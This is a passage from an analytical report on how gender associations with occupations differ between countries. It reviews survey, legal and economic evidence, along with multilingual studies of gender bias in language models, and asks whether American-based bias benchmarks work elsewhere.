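Of these researchers, only Kazemi and colleagues covered India and Africa. They recruited 695 adults through Facebook advertisements: 260 in Kenya, 205 in India, 200 in Nigeria and 30 in the United States. Respondents could choose English or a main local language. Each answered questions about 12 occupations and 10 activities at home, such as shopping for groceries. The researchers scored the answers from −2 (most male) to +2 (most female) and averaged them for each country.

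They also chose their jobs differently. Specialists in gender and development picked roles that people would recognise in all the countries, rather than ones with a known Western stereotype. On this list, respondents everywhere associated engineering and handicraft work with men, and care of the elderly with women. But they differed over service jobs, and here India stood apart from the other three countries:

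| Job | India | Elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| Secretary | Associated with men | Strongly associated with women in the United States |
| Waiter or bartender | Clearly associated with men | Close to neutral |
| Hairdresser or beautician | Close to neutral | Associated with women, most strongly in the United States |

Of the three jobs, only secretary is associated with different genders in different countries. The other two differ only in the strength of the association, although a key that had to assign every job to one gender could easily get them wrong. The answers also don't divide the West from everyone else. Kenyans and Nigerians were closer to Americans than to Indians on these jobs, and in Froehlich and colleagues' survey, respondents in all ten countries, including China and Indonesia, thought that most secretaries were women. Replacing the American key with a single "non-Western" one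 would therefore introduce new mistakes.

The neutral score for hairdressers may be an average of two strong, opposite associations. The question covered a "hairdresser or beautician", and Kazemi and colleagues contrast parlour styling with roadside barbering. If Indian respondents associated barbers with men and beauticians with women, the average could be close to zero even though nobody thought either job was mixed.

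The survey answers matched official statistics much better in the United States than in India. In India, the correlation was 0.89 for formal jobs (doctor, teacher, legislator, secretary and engineer) but −0.01 for informal work. Kazemi and colleagues attribute the low correlation to official surveys that miss many women in informal work. The finding about secretaries therefore comes from the best-supported part of the data, though a correlation can't confirm that most Indian secretaries are men.

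The samples are a reason for some caution. Kazemi and colleagues say that people who answer a survey on Facebook tend to be younger, more urban and better educated than others in their country, though they are also more likely to use a chatbot. The American sample had only thirty people, but their answers closely matched the official figures. There were no comparable statistics for Kenya or Nigeria.

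Translation was a problem here too. The Yoruba version mixes up "cook" and "police officer". The Hausa question about medical doctors begins with a phrase that usually means nursing and adds the word for doctor in brackets. Only 41 people answered in Yoruba and 47 in Hausa, so these errors can't have changed the Nigerian averages much, and they don't affect the Indian results.

Reversals between countries would lower the bias that a benchmark measures. Suppose a tester made a key from Burnel and colleagues' French ratings, using a cutoff of 50 as WinoBias does, and applied it in Brazil. The key would assign the wrong gender to seven of the 56 jobs: cook, pastry chef, the two kinds of educator, translator, singer and comedian. By the formula given earlier, *b*(1 − 2*r*), a model with a stereotyped bias of 20 points on every job would get an average score of 15. If the tester left out every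 job that was neutral in either country, only cook and pastry chef would be wrong, out of 49 jobs, and the score would be about 18.

A key therefore works much better in other countries if it leaves out jobs that lean only slightly male or female. But it would still be wrong about "secretary" in India, where respondents associated the job with men even though it is one of the most strongly female jobs in American data. A tester can find a reversal like that only by asking people in the country or looking at its statistics.

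## Whether the differences come from choice or constraint

Until January 2025, Kyrgyz law barred women from more than 400 occupations, according to Equality Now's *Kyrgyzstan Lifts Professional Bans for Women* (2025). A tester who used that country's labour statistics as a local baseline would have rewarded a chatbot for reproducing the effects of the ban. In another country, the same jobs might be open to everyone but attract few women. The female shares could be identical, but there would be a stronger case for using the second country's figures as a baseline because women there were not shut out of the jobs.

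The cause of the differences matters most to supporters of local standards, who often defend those standards as a way of respecting how a society chooses to live. That defence is weak if legislators or employers made the choice and women had no say. Supporters of a human-rights standard also need to know the cause, because they object to unequal access rather than uneven numbers.

Many cases fall between a ban and a free choice. A woman may avoid taxi driving because passengers harass women drivers, and a man may avoid nursing because his friends would laugh at him. People also adapt their wishes to the options they have, as Nussbaum's brick carrier did, so even a sincere preference can result from exclusion.

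### Legal bars on women's work

The main source on these laws is the World Bank's *Women, Business and the Law 2026*, the latest annual study of 190 economies, with data up to 1 October 2025. It scores each economy's laws in ten areas, from safety to pensions. The average score is 67 out of 100, and only 4% of women live in economies with nearly full legal equality (World Bank, 2026).

Job bans are a small part of that score. The World Bank's *Opening the doors* counts them separately, using the 2024 database. In 59 of the 190 economies, women faced restrictions in at least one sector, such as mining, construction or transport. Mining was restricted most often, in about a quarter of economies. Restrictions existed in 62.5% of South Asian countries and 39% of those in Europe and Central Asia. Papua New Guinea barred women from mining and energy, which include some of its best-paid jobs.

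Older counts are higher than 59 partly because they cover more kinds of restriction. The World Economic Forum (2018) cited a World Bank figure of 104 economies, and a later World Bank edition gave 86. The count of 86 includes bans on night work and on jobs deemed dangerous, and the count of 104 also includes limits on when and where women may work. The fall to 59 therefore exaggerates how many countries have changed their laws.

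Even so, many countries have lifted restrictions on women's work. In 2023 Azerbaijan lifted restrictions on more than 600 occupations, and Sierra Leone ended them in every sector. The World Bank (2026) reports that Madagascar and Somalia opened construction, manufacturing and agriculture to women, and that the Kyrgyz Republic removed its bans in seven sectors and in dangerous jobs. Egypt ended its bans on night work and certain hazardous jobs, though EnterpriseAM's *World Bank ranks Egypt most improved in women's legal rights* (2026) notes that women still face restrictions in some energy jobs. Russia has cut its list of closed occupations by more than three-quarters but has not abolished it. Российская газета's *Список недоступных для женщин профессий в РФ сократился* (2026) quotes a deputy labour minister who attributed the cut to safer production methods and digital technology.

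The Kyrgyz repeal also shows why a ban is poor evidence of a society's values. In 2023 a Kyrgyz lawyer, Ainura Osmonalieva, challenged the list of banned jobs in the Constitutional Court. She called it a legacy of the Soviet Union and said women should decide whether to put motherhood or a career first. The court upheld the ban but told the government to update the list, and parliament later adopted a labour code that restricts only pregnant and breastfeeding women. A tester who had treated the old list as Kyrgyz culture would have endorsed a Soviet rule that some of the Kyrgyz women it affected opposed.

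Laws that bar women from certain jobs can explain why women are missing from particular mines or building sites, but not why so few men become nurses. They also can't be the main reason that nearly all the world's commercial drivers are men, since most countries let women do the work. They are unlikely to explain the Indian association between secretaries and men, since they mostly cover industrial, agricultural and transport work, not office work.

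Women can also face constraints where no law bars them from a job. According to the World Bank's *Gender equality is smart economics*, 47 of 190 economies have no law against sexual harassment at work, and 112 offer families no financial or tax support for childcare. Legal experts gave the enforcement of equality laws an average score of 53 out of 100. A mine manager may therefore go on rejecting women after a country repeals its ban on hiring them, and the labour statistics may hardly change.

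### How jobs shape beliefs about women and men

The psychologist Alice Eagly's social role theory explains how people come to associate women and men with different traits. As Froehlich and colleagues summarise it, women more often look after children and old people, and men more often hold positions of authority. Observers assume that people have the traits their roles require, so they come to think of women as warm and men as assertive. These beliefs can affect which jobs people seek and whom employers hire.

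Psychologists call the first group of traits communal (warm, caring, helpful) and the second agentic (ambitious, competitive, courageous). Nater, Miller, Eagly and Sczesny published the largest recent test of the theory in the *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences* in January 2026. They compared Gallup polls from 22 nations in 1995 with polls from 40 nations in 2023. More than 25,000 people answered questions about which traits were typical of women and men, according to the University of Bern's *Gender stereotypes reflect what women and men do in their society*.

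In every nation and in both years, respondents thought men were more agentic and women more communal. Most people in most nations saw no difference in competence, meaning traits such as intelligence and creativity. People were more likely to think of women as communal in nations where women were more concentrated in care and service jobs, and more likely to think the sexes were equally competent in nations where more women earned degrees.

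Where women had more political power and led more government agencies, people ascribed more communal traits to women but not more agentic ones. Northwestern University's *Gender stereotypes reflect the division of labor between women and men* suggests that this is because women more often run agencies for families and children than agencies for finance or defence. This explanation is plausible, but it makes the theory harder to refute, because a link between women's leadership and a more agentic image would have supported the theory too. A stronger test would compare countries where women run finance ministries with countries where they run family ministries.

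The polls asked about traits, not occupations, and their results are correlations, so they don't show which causes which. Women may seem caring because many of them are teachers, or employers may hire women as teachers because they think women are caring, and social role theory allows both explanations.

The theory also doesn't explain why women and men hold different jobs. Suppose a law keeps women out of mines for 50 years. People see only male miners, conclude that men are tougher, and still think so after the law changes. A survey of their beliefs would then reflect the ban, even if every respondent answered honestly and opposed it. Replacing labour statistics with a survey therefore doesn't remove the influence of past exclusion from a local baseline.

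### Whether differences grow as countries get richer

Several studies have found larger gender differences in richer or more equal countries, a pattern researchers call the gender-equality paradox. It seems paradoxical because one would expect countries to become less divided by gender as they get richer and repeal discriminatory laws. If that happened, some of the remaining differences might be matters of choice.

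Charles and Bradley (2009), in *Indulging Our Gendered Selves?*, compared what women and men studied at universities and colleges in 44 countries and territories. Women and men were generally more segregated by field of study in the more economically developed places. Charles and Bradley distinguish this horizontal segregation from vertical segregation, the exclusion of women from high-status positions. Vertical segregation has declined as support for equality has grown, but horizontal segregation need not decline, because people tend to see it as the result of free choice.

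One explanation for the pattern combines gender essentialism, the belief that women and men are fundamentally and innately different, with the belief that people should choose studies and work that express who they are. A student in a poor country may study engineering because it pays, even if she dislikes it. A student in a rich country can better afford to follow her interests, but she has grown up hearing that girls don't like maths, which may have shaped those interests. Rich economies also have many service jobs that people regard as women's work, so more careers fit the stereotype.

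The growth of services could increase occupational segregation even if nobody's preferences changed. In a poor country, a woman may look after her husband's parents without pay, so labour statistics don't count her as a carer. In a rich country, a woman may do the same work for wages and be counted. The rich country would have a larger female-dominated occupation, although women did the caring in both.

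Napp (2023), in *Gender stereotypes embedded in natural language*, looked for the paradox in text from more than 70 countries, using word embeddings from 82 language editions of Wikipedia and 75 languages in Common Crawl, a large collection of web pages. Napp used translated word lists to measure how strongly each language linked men with careers, maths and science, and women with family and the arts. The main measure was the raw difference in cosines, which reflects the size of the gap better than an effect size does. In the web text, the career-family score was 0.042 for the United States and −0.003 for Bangladesh.

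Napp then matched each language to the country that contributed most to its Wikipedia. Among the 63 countries with complete data, those one standard deviation higher in national income scored on average 0.54 standard deviations higher on the combined stereotype measure. The corresponding difference was 0.67 for individualism, an index of how far a culture puts individuals before groups. When Napp included both in one analysis, only individualism still predicted the score. Stereotypes were also stronger in countries with more egalitarian values, but this link mostly disappeared after Napp accounted for either income or individualism.

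Data quality could produce some of this pattern. Poorer countries often have less text online, and word embeddings trained on less text are less reliable, which tends to push measured associations towards zero. Napp found similar results among the largest contributors to Wikipedia and among the mostly rich members of the OECD, so data quality is probably not the whole explanation. But the Wikipedia and web scores for the same languages correlated at only 0.59. The scores also measure broad themes, not occupations, and Napp notes that stereotypes about men's authority over women might be stronger in poorer countries.

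Some evidence from people rather than text also supports the paradox. PsyPost's *Economic development strengthens gender stereotypes on career and family, study finds* describes data from 2005 to 2020 in which people in richer countries more strongly associated men with careers and women with family. But the ten-country survey by Froehlich and colleagues, which asked directly about jobs, found that the perceived gap between men's and women's jobs did not depend on a country's gender inequality. The paradox may therefore hold for associations with career and family but not for beliefs about who does which job.

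The best-known dispute is about science degrees. In *The Gender-Equality Paradox in STEM Education* (2018), the psychologists Gijsbert Stoet and David Geary reported that women were less inclined to take degrees in science, technology, engineering and maths (STEM) in countries with more gender equality. They suggested that women in less equal countries, which are often poorer, have stronger financial reasons to choose these subjects.

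Sarah Richardson, Meredith Reiches and colleagues replied in 2020 that the result depended heavily on the measures used for STEM graduates and equality. Stoet and Geary's measure compared the percentage of female graduates who took STEM degrees with the percentage of male graduates who did. If 10% of the women and 30% of the men took them, the measure would be 10 / (10 + 30), or 25%. But if the graduates were 60 women and 40 men, six women and 12 men would have STEM degrees, so women would make up 33% of STEM graduates. Richardson and colleagues found that the relationship weakened when they used women's actual share of STEM graduates, and that it disappeared with a different index of equality. Stoet and Geary answered that their measure better reflects what students choose, because it does not depend on how many women go to university. They also pointed to similar patterns in other areas,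 such as personality.

Their measure is suitable for studying preferences, while women's actual share shows who ends up working in the laboratory. Neither can show whether a preference is innate or learned.

*Gendered Self-Views Across 62 Countries* (2023) tested rival theories using the self-descriptions of 28,640 people. Social role theory predicted that women and men would differ more in less egalitarian countries. Evolutionary theories, and theories about how people form their self-image, predicted the opposite, because people in egalitarian countries have more freedom to express themselves. Each prediction held for one type of trait, as women and men in more egalitarian countries differed less in agentic traits but more in communal ones. This was mainly because men's self-descriptions varied between countries.

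Several mechanisms could make differences larger in rich countries. Free societies may let people act on innate preferences, as some evolutionary theorists think, or encourage them to express learned ones, as Charles and Bradley argue. Napp favours a third explanation, that people in rich and traditional societies interpret the same behaviour differently. When a woman in a traditional society stays at home with her children, others may think she is following the rules, but in a rich society they may conclude that this is what women want. That belief would strengthen the stereotype even if women behaved the same way in both places.

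All three explanations fit a correlation between wealth and stereotypes, so the correlation isn't evidence for one over the others. But it undermines the assumption that American associations show what people everywhere would choose once discrimination ended. It is equally possible that Americans face fewer legal barriers but learn some stereotypes more thoroughly.

### What the children of immigrants do

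Irmert (2026), in *Bound by Tradition*, tried to separate culture from laws and economic conditions by comparing people who were born and grew up in the same country but whose parents came from different countries. They face the same labour market, but may have learned different ideas at home about which jobs suit men or women. Comparing nurses in two countries, for example, can't isolate culture, because the countries differ in pay, training and childcare as well as in attitudes.

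The method, which economists call the epidemiological approach, works in four steps:

1. For each person, Irmert lists every occupation they could have entered and marks the one they actually work in.
2. Next to each occupation goes its female share in the country their parents came from.
3. The analysis tests whether men are less likely to work in an occupation if its female share in their parents' country is higher.
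4. It then repeats the test for women, who should be more likely to enter such an occupation if they follow the norm.

Irmert applied this to a survey covering 39 European countries and to records of the whole Swedish population. In both, if women's share of an occupation was 10 percentage points higher in the parents' country, this made men about 4 to 7% less likely to work in it. The change is relative, so if 2% of men would otherwise have entered an occupation, about 1.9% would.

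Women showed no similar effect. In the European survey the estimate was close to zero, and in Sweden women were, if anything, less likely to enter jobs that were female-dominated in their parents' country. Irmert found the same pattern in the survey among women in countries about as equal as Sweden. This negative association came from college-educated women, whereas the effect on men came from those without a college education. An occupation's female share in the country where people lived predicted the choices of both men and women, but its female share in their parents' country predicted only men's.

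The share of women in an occupation is only a proxy for a gender norm, since a job can be mostly female without anyone thinking it improper for men. Irmert therefore ran an experiment in two countries, in which people read about imaginary workers in jobs typical or untypical of their gender. Respondents rated men in female-dominated jobs as less aspirational and a poorer fit than women in the same jobs, and expected others to do the same. Women in male-dominated jobs faced no such consistent penalty. *How Women and Men Should (Not) Be* also found strict rules for men. Its 4,327 participants in seven nations thought men should be ambitious and should not seem weak or naive.

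Expectations of men also vary with culture. *Does Culture Moderate Gender Stereotypes?* (2024) found, across 62 nations, that people in collectivist countries wanted men to be relatively more communal than people in individualist countries did. Expectations of men followed a nation's core values more closely than expectations of women did. The ideas of a suitable job that parents pass on might therefore differ more between countries for sons than for daughters.

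Family contacts, rather than norms, may explain the pattern. A man whose uncles all drive lorries may become a driver because they can find him a job. But contacts should help daughters too, through mothers and aunts, and Irmert found no such pattern among women.

The inherited effect is small compared with the differences between countries. Suppose an occupation employs 100 women and 100 men. If men become 4 to 7% less likely to enter it and women don't change, it will employ 93 to 96 men, and the female share will rise from 50% to about 51 or 52%. A 10-point difference between the parents' countries would thus shrink to only one or two points among their children. Norms may have a larger effect in the parents' own countries, where neighbours and employers share them, but Irmert's method can't measure that.

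It is also debatable whether a man who follows such a norm is choosing freely. The law lets him become a nurse, and he may sincerely prefer another job. But if he prefers it because he expects people to think less of him as a nurse, the norm has narrowed his options. The finding therefore gives supporters of local standards some evidence that culture affects who does which job, but no evidence that people would endorse the result if the social penalty disappeared.

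### Telling the causes apart

Repeals can help show whether legal bans keep women out of jobs. If women's share of mining jobs rose in Kyrgyzstan after 2025 but not in similar countries that kept their bans, the law was probably holding women back. If the share stayed the same, the reason could be that women don't want the work, that managers won't hire them, or that they never trained for jobs they couldn't legally do. Researchers would then need to know how many women applied and what happened to their applications.

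Many countries have no recent published figures for even the first comparison. In the World Bank's 2024 count, only 90 of 190 economies had published employment data by sector and sex in the previous three years, and 80 had done so for mining.

Indians' association of secretaries with men is even harder to explain. Social role theory suggests that people who mostly see male secretaries will think of the job as men's work, but it doesn't explain how men came to hold those jobs. Employers may prefer men, families may object to daughters working in offices, or men may compete harder for secure jobs where these are scarce. None of the international studies distinguishes between these causes for Indian secretaries, so a tester who knows which gender Indians associate with the job still doesn't know whether women have had a fair chance to do it.

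## Whether language models follow local associations

A language model might learn one set of occupation-gender associations, mostly from English text, and apply it to every country. Or it might adapt to the country, treating secretaries as men when a user writes about India and as women when a user writes about the United States. Testing in English would show a good deal about how the first kind of model behaves everywhere, but not how the second kind behaves in Hindi.

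Researchers can indicate a place to a model by naming the country in the prompt or by writing the prompt in a local language. The two methods can have very different effects.

### Direct questions

Kazemi and colleagues provide the most direct evidence. They asked eight models the questions from their four-country survey, which covered 22 roles at work and at home. Five were general models: GPT-5.1, Llama 3 8B, Llama 3.1 8B, Llama 4 Scout and Mistral Small. Developers had adapted the other three to local languages: Sarvam-M for India, UlizaLlama3 for Kenya and N-ATLaS for Nigeria.

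Each prompt named a country and a role and asked who typically does that role there. The role's name was in the local language and the rest of the prompt was in English. A separate model, GPT-4o mini, converted each answer to the survey's scale, from −2 (almost always men) to +2 (almost always women).

For the five general models, the correlation with local people's answers averaged 0.81 across the four countries, so the models ranked the roles in roughly the same order as people in each country did.

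This is weaker evidence of adaptation than it looks. People in all four countries associated engineering with men and care of the elderly with women, so a model that gave American answers about every country would get those roles right. Its correlation with the Indian survey could be high even if it was wrong about Indian secretaries. The average answer for "secretary" across all models and countries was +0.94, a clear association with women, but we can't tell from that average what the models answered about India. A stricter test would be whether a model's answers about India fit the Indian survey better than they fit the American one.

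### Scripts about the same roles

Kazemi and colleagues then had the models write about the same 22 roles, using prompts that didn't mention gender. A typical prompt asked for a script for a short video about an American person working as a doctor. Other prompts asked for longer videos, podcasts, films or images. GPT-4o mini identified the main character's gender, and the researchers scored a woman as +2, a man as −2 and an unclear case as 0. In a sample of 71 scripts where two human readers both identified a woman or a man, GPT-4o mini agreed with them on 69.

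The scripts scored 0.72 points more male than the answers to direct questions, and the correlation with the survey fell by about 0.23 on average. Six of the eight models shifted significantly towards men. The size of the shift is uncertain, because it ranged from 0.42 to 0.72 depending on which program scored the direct answers. When the researchers put the direct answers on the same three-point scale as the scripts, the shift was 0.54 and just short of statistical significance in their strictest test.

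The shift also varied by job:

| Job | Direct questions | Scripts and other media |
|---|---|---|
| Primary teacher | +1.73 | +0.49 |
| Hairdresser | +1.37 | +0.48 |
| Cook | +1.16 | −0.94 |
| Secretary | +0.94 | +0.51 |
| Waiter or bartender | −0.54 | −1.39 |
| Doctor | −0.81 | −0.33 |
| Engineer | −1.27 | −1.05 |
| Legislator | −1.44 | −0.66 |

Cooks changed from mostly women to mostly men. The Yoruba mix-up between "cook" and "police officer" may have contributed, but Yoruba was only one of the languages, so it can't explain the whole change.

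Doctors, engineers and legislators moved the other way, with more women in the scripts than the direct answers implied. Kazemi and colleagues think these roles were already so male that they had little room to become more so. But the doctors' score of −0.81 was a long way from −2, and waiters started at a similar level and became much more male. Models may also tend to cast women in prestigious jobs and men in manual or low-paid ones. *Generating the Modal Worker* (2025) describes a similar pattern in workers that models invented for 41 occupations. Compared with American labour statistics, the models over-represented women in professional jobs and in traditionally female ones, while manual labour remained strongly male.

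### The difference between Hindi and English

The male shift was much larger in some languages than in others. Kazemi and colleagues converted the average scores into male shares, so that −2 becomes 100% and +2 becomes 0%:

| Language of prompt | Country named | Male share, direct questions | Male share, scripts and other media |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hindi | India | 50.5% | 84.4% |
| Yoruba | Nigeria | 39.1% | 71.9% |
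| Swahili | Kenya | 46.6% | 62.4% |
| Hausa | Nigeria | 40.8% | 50.3% |
| English | United States | 41.1% | 51.3% |
| English | Kenya | 44.9% | 51.3% |
| English | Nigeria | 43.0% | 51.3% |
| English | India | 46.6% | 51.3% |

In Hindi, Yoruba and Swahili, but not in Hausa, the shift was significantly larger than in English prompts about the same country. Kazemi and colleagues also report an overall male share of 66% for generated media, but this must mostly reflect the local languages, since the English share was close to half.

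The English share is 51.3% for all four countries. Four separate sets of 5,500 responses would be very unlikely to produce the same figure, so the table probably repeats one pooled figure. If so, it can't show whether naming India instead of the United States changes who appears in an English script.

The wording of the prompts may explain part of the difference between languages. The published Hindi example uses a grammatically masculine word for "person" and a masculine verb form. This is ordinary Hindi for someone of unknown gender, but it may lead a model to write about a man. The Hausa example asks for a script about several Nigerian doctors, while the prompts in the other languages ask for a script about one doctor. Grammar can't be the whole explanation, though, because there was still a shift in Yoruba and Swahili, which don't have masculine and feminine forms of this kind.

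Kazemi and colleagues suggest that models learn the male lean from films and television, where about three-quarters of characters are men. Bollywood and Nollywood scripts may make up much of the Hindi and Yoruba text available for training. However, the models' English scripts were almost evenly split, even though one study of American television and family films found that 80.5% of characters with jobs were men. Developers may have trained their models to avoid male defaults mainly in English, leaving those defaults in place in other languages, but the experiment didn't test this.

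One result does point to training data. UlizaLlama3 was the only model that shifted towards women, by 0.26 points. Its developers adapted Llama 3 to Swahili using conversations that mostly involved pregnant women and new mothers. N-ATLaS, which also started from Llama 3, shifted 0.75 points towards men. A model adapted to a country's language may therefore pick up associations from whatever conversations its developers had available.

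### Asking the model to do better

Kazemi and colleagues tested three instructions that a developer might add to a prompt to try to remove the male lean. The first asked for a diverse and balanced representation of genders, the second asked the model to match the real demographics of the role in that country, and the third told it not to default to a male protagonist.

For GPT-5.1, the correlation with the local survey was 0.45 without instructions. It fell to −0.22 when the model was asked for balance and to −0.09 when it was warned against a male default. A negative correlation means the model tended to cast more women in the roles that people associated more strongly with men. Each instruction made the output more female than the survey for every model except UlizaLlama3.

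Asking for realism avoided this overshoot but didn't help either, changing the correlation by between −0.19 and +0.01 across the models. The models had matched the survey well when asked directly, so lack of knowledge is probably not the main problem. They seem not to use that knowledge when they write a script.

The experiment had no control instruction, such as a request unrelated to gender, so some of the changes may come from adding a sentence, whatever it says. A lower correlation is a failure only for a developer who wants to match the local survey. A developer who wants equal numbers of women and men would judge the instructions differently.

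### Job advice for people from 25 countries

Models may also treat people differently according to their nationality. In *Colombian Waitresses y Jueces canadienses*, Forcada Rodríguez, Perez-de-Viñaspre and colleagues (2025) asked five models to recommend jobs for a friend who had just lost their job and would have to return to their home country if they didn't find work. The researchers varied the friend's home country, pronoun and country of residence, and wrote the prompts in English, Spanish and German. They ran 300,000 prompts and sorted the suggested jobs into 22 categories.

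The language of the prompt affected the results more consistently than the country where the friend lived. Spanish prompts generally led to more even recommendations than English or German ones. But only two of the models, Llama 3 8B and its instruction-tuned version, could handle all three languages.

Job recommendations also depended on the combination of gender and nationality. For Canadians, the model Latxa often recommended project management to men and cleaning or care work to women. Women from countries such as Costa Rica and Morocco often got suggestions for low-status jobs. A model could look balanced on gender or nationality alone and still be unbalanced for a group such as Moroccan women.

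Latxa is a version of Llama 2 with extra training on Basque, a language without grammatical gender. It nevertheless showed more gender bias than Llama 2 in English, the only language in which the researchers tested it.

This study can't show whether models follow local associations. The prompts describe migrants, so a recommendation that a Colombian woman in the United States become a waitress reveals a stereotype about Colombian women, not what Colombians think about waiting tables. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues also compared the recommendations with an equal distribution rather than with any country's statistics or survey answers. They acknowledge that an equal distribution may not be the right comparison, since a society may need more teachers than architects.

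### The same stereotypes in 30 European languages

*EuroGEST* (Rowe, Klimaszewski and colleagues, 2025) provides the best evidence that models have the same associations across languages. The researchers tested 24 models in 30 European languages on 16 stereotypes, such as "women are empathetic" and "men are leaders". They machine-translated English sentences such as "I am emotional". The speaker's gender changes the ending of "emotional" in Slovak but not in English, so they added "he said" or "she said" to the English sentences.

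The test compares the probabilities a model assigns to the masculine and feminine versions of a sentence. If the average probability per token (a word or word fragment) is *m* for the masculine version and *f* for the feminine, the sentence's masculine rate is *m*/(*m* + *f*). The researchers averaged these rates separately for stereotypes about men and stereotypes about women, then divided the first average by the second. Hypothetical averages of 0.60 and 0.50 would give 1.2. A result of 1 means no stereotyping, even if the model generally favours masculine forms, because that preference raises both averages.

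Thirteen of the 16 stereotypes appeared consistently across the models and languages. The strongest were that women are beautiful, empathetic and neat, and that men are strong, tough and professional and are leaders. Larger models generally stereotyped more. Some associations differed locally. In Czech, for example, three models linked childishness more with women, although the test treats it as a stereotype about men.

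Some of this uniformity comes from the design. The test used translations of the same English sentences in every language, so it could show that a familiar stereotype was missing from a language but could not detect a local one. Rowe and colleagues acknowledge that their list may reflect the norms of English-speaking countries. The list also covers traits and broad roles, so the results don't show whether a model links secretaries with women in all 30 languages.

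Another problem is that a sentence and its opposite may produce the same gender preference. In *The Missing Minimal Pair*, for example, a Llama model assigned a higher probability to "girls" than to "boys" before both "are good at math" and "are bad at math". The paper found such contradictions in 17 to 30% of the stereotypes it tested. Those stereotypes came from SHADES, and EuroGEST is partly protected from this problem because it compares stereotypes about men with those about women. Still, a result for one stereotype in one language is not very reliable.

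### Names for Persian engineers

In *Probing Gender Bias in Multilingual LLMs*, Kalhor and Bahrak (2025) asked four models to suggest names for people in various professions and academic fields. Persian has no gendered pronouns, so a name is a useful clue to the gender a model associates with a profession or field. The models gave Persian names when prompted in Persian and English names when prompted in English.

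In both English and Persian, the models usually gave nurses and psychologists women's names, but almost never did so for engineers, plumbers and carpenters. For academic fields, they gave men's names more often in Persian than in English. Gemini 2.0 Flash produced no women's names at all for engineering and technology in Persian. Kalhor and Bahrak cite UNESCO figures that women are about 70% of engineering and science graduates in Iran, and infer that the models may be reproducing Western stereotypes. But if many of these graduates don't work as engineers, a man's name could fit the local workforce well.

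The study is also inconsistent about which language is more biased. It concludes that gender gaps are larger in Persian, but its index of imbalance is higher in English for every model except Gemini. The index measures distance from an even split in either direction, so a field with 20% women's names would score 0.6 and one with 90% would score 0.8. English output could therefore include more women and still get a worse score.

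### The task can matter as much as the language

In *Beyond Surface Cues*, Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026) collected 89,253 outputs about 18 occupations from 12 models in English, French and Chinese. They tested only nine of the models in French. In one task, the model chose a word such as "male" or "woman" to describe a person in the occupation. In another it wrote a story, and in a third it wrote a news report.

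Each occupation has two scores. The stereotype score is the proportion of characters whose gender fits the stereotype minus the proportion whose gender goes against it. The balance score is the proportion of women minus the proportion of men. If a model made 40 of 50 nurses women and the other 10 men, both scores would be 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6.

How stereotyped the models' output was in each language varied by task, so no single figure could describe it. In English, the stereotype score was between 0.5 and 0.8 when models chose a word, but only 0.1 to 0.4 in stories and about zero in news reports. English news reports contained far more women than men. French stories leaned strongly towards men, while the other two French tasks leaned towards women. In Chinese, the stereotype score was between 0.2 and 0.7 and varied much less between tasks.

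The researchers classified the same eight occupations as female-typed and the same ten as male-typed in all three languages. If an occupation's gender association reversed between countries, it would therefore look like a weaker stereotype rather than a local association.

Feng and colleagues also explain why a story can seem more local than it is. They extracted cultural details from the texts, such as names, foods and places, and trained a program to guess from these details which language the model had written each text in. It was right 99% of the time with the original wording, 72% after translation into English, and 56% after they also hid the names. Random guessing would be right 33% of the time. A story about Grandma Li in Beijing may look adapted to China even if the model assigns jobs to women and men just as it does in English.

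### A comparison with people's personalities

Choi, Ahn and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring LLM Gender Bias to Human Baselines*, compared models with data from particular countries, though on personality traits, not jobs. In English, Korean, Japanese and Chinese, they told six models that they had decided to hire a candidate, gave only the candidate's sex, and asked for ratings on a standard personality questionnaire.

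The main comparison concerned emotionality, which includes fearfulness and sentimentality. The table gives the women's average minus the men's average, divided by the standard deviation:

| | English | Korean | Japanese | Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People's ratings of themselves | 0.98 (United States) | 0.41 (South Korea) | 0.47 (Japan) | 0.65 (Hong Kong) |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 1.49 | 2.04 | 1.72 | 1.52 |
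| GPT-5.2 | 1.76 | 0.93 | 1.47 | 1.35 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.81 | 0.64 | 0.69 | 0.80 |
| DeepSeek | 0.18 | 0.26 | 0.52 | 0.11 |
| Syn-Pro (Japan) | 0.19 | 0.22 | 0.54 | 0.32 |
| HyperCLOVA X (South Korea) | 0.06 | 0.16 | 0.09 | 0.18 |

In Korean, Claude's gap was five times the one that Koreans reported. GPT's gap was smaller in all three Asian languages than in English, and it exceeded the local figures because those were lower still. Choi and colleagues nonetheless describe the American models as amplifying stereotypes in other languages. Gemini's four gaps fall in the same order as the human ones and Claude's in the reverse order, but with only four languages either could be a coincidence.

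The human figures are also hard to compare with the models' figures. People described themselves, whereas the models described an unknown candidate, and people may hold stronger stereotypes about others than their self-descriptions suggest. Repeated answers from one model may vary less than answers from hundreds of people, and dividing by a smaller standard deviation makes the same gap look larger.

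### Why the findings conflict

Talukdar and Salmani (2026), in *AI, Bias, and Inclusion*, report that gender associations largely kept the same direction in Canada, Germany, India and Bangladesh. They had GPT-3.5 write 360 short stories about nine professions. Nurses were women in 90% of the stories, and construction workers were men in 95%. The exception was civil engineers, who were women in six of ten German stories but none of the ten Indian ones.

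However, the prompts never named a country. The researchers used separate accounts and routed their internet connections through each country, but the model may not have received any information about location. If so, we would expect similar stories across countries. The difference between German and Indian civil engineers could also be chance. With ten stories each, a gap that large would occur about 1% of the time if location made no difference, and there are 54 such comparisons across nine professions and four countries.

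This result is therefore compatible with the large difference between English and Hindi scripts. EuroGEST's finding is also compatible with that difference, because it concerns the order of associations and not the overall number of men. A model can link empathy with women in every language and still cast more men as main characters in some of them.

A model's output can change with the language of the prompt without adapting to local people. Kazemi and colleagues found that prompts in local languages did not reliably bring the models' answers closer to the survey results than English prompts about the same country. The Hindi scripts were far more male than the models' answers about India. The best evidence of adaptation is still the correlation of 0.81, which came from prompts that named the country and asked about gender directly.

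The age of the models may explain some of the remaining disagreement, but these studies can't separate its effect from those of size and task. In Kazemi and colleagues' experiment, the male shift was 1.09 points for Llama 3 8B and 0.52 for GPT-5.1, which is newer and more capable. Forcada Rodríguez and colleagues found less bias in job recommendations from models trained to follow instructions, whereas Rowe and colleagues found no consistent improvement in sentence probabilities. Both findings may be right, since the tasks were different.

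Most of the tested models now have successors, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, GPT-5.1, GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5, Gemini 2.0 Flash, Gemini 2.5 Pro, Grok 4, Llama 2 and Llama 3. Developers can keep using the two Llama models because their files are public. The exact figures may not hold for current models. Newer models might no longer lean male in Hindi, but an improvement in English wouldn't be evidence of that.

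### What an English test with an American key would miss

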